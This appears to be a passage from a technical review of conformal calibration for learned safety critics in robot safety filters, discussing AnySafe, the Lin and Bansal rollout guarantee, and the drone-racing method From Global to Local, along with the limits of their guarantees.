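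A system can use conformal calibration without correcting its critic. In *AnySafe* by Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), a user shows the robot an image of a situation to avoid. Conformal prediction sets how similar a situation must be to that image to count as a failure, and the system applies the same threshold to the critic's value. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the critic's errors are small, because calibrating the value directly would require knowing which states are truly unsafe.

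### Which policy and which states the guarantee covers

In the method of Lin and Bansal, each rollout follows the critic's recommended policy from the first step. If the rollout stays safe, the best possible policy would also have stayed safe from the same starting state. If it fails, a better policy might have succeeded. A poor policy therefore makes the accepted region smaller but doesn't invalidate the guarantee, provided the system keeps using the same policy after the test.

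The guarantee also assumes that new states come from the same distribution as the samples, which were spread evenly over the accepted region. But a filter usually lets a task policy act and takes over only near the edge of that region. Suppose 0.1% of the region is unsafe and all the unsafe states lie in its outermost 1%. If the filter takes over at states spread evenly through this outer layer, one takeover in ten will fail.

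*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar et al., 2026) samples closer to the agent's current state. In its simulated race, a drone must overtake an opponent safely and fly through a gate before the opponent does. The method starts with a cautious certified region, based on how far apart simulated flights drift when they start close together. When the drone is outside this region, the method simulates flights from a ball of states around the nearest point on the region's edge and shrinks the ball until a batch of flights has no failures. The learned policy controls the drone while it is in the certified region or the ball. Elsewhere, a model-based controller steers it back.

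A batch of only 158 rollouts supports a weak guarantee: with 99.9% confidence, at most 10% of the states in the ball lead to failure. Smith and colleagues chose these values to limit computation during the race, but a full decision still took 126 milliseconds on average, longer than the 100 milliseconds between control steps. They certify only the final batch and leave analysis of the repeated shrinking to future work. If every batch uses new samples, ten batches have at most a 1% chance of passing a ball where more than 10% of states lead to failure.

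Smith and colleagues state that their bounds apply to the distributions they sampled from, not to the states the drone reaches in a race. They therefore also ran races from 500 random starting states, and their system succeeded more often than every alternative they tested. These races cover the states the drone reaches, but they test the learned policy, the certified regions and the backup controller together, so the success rate doesn't measure the critic's accuracy.
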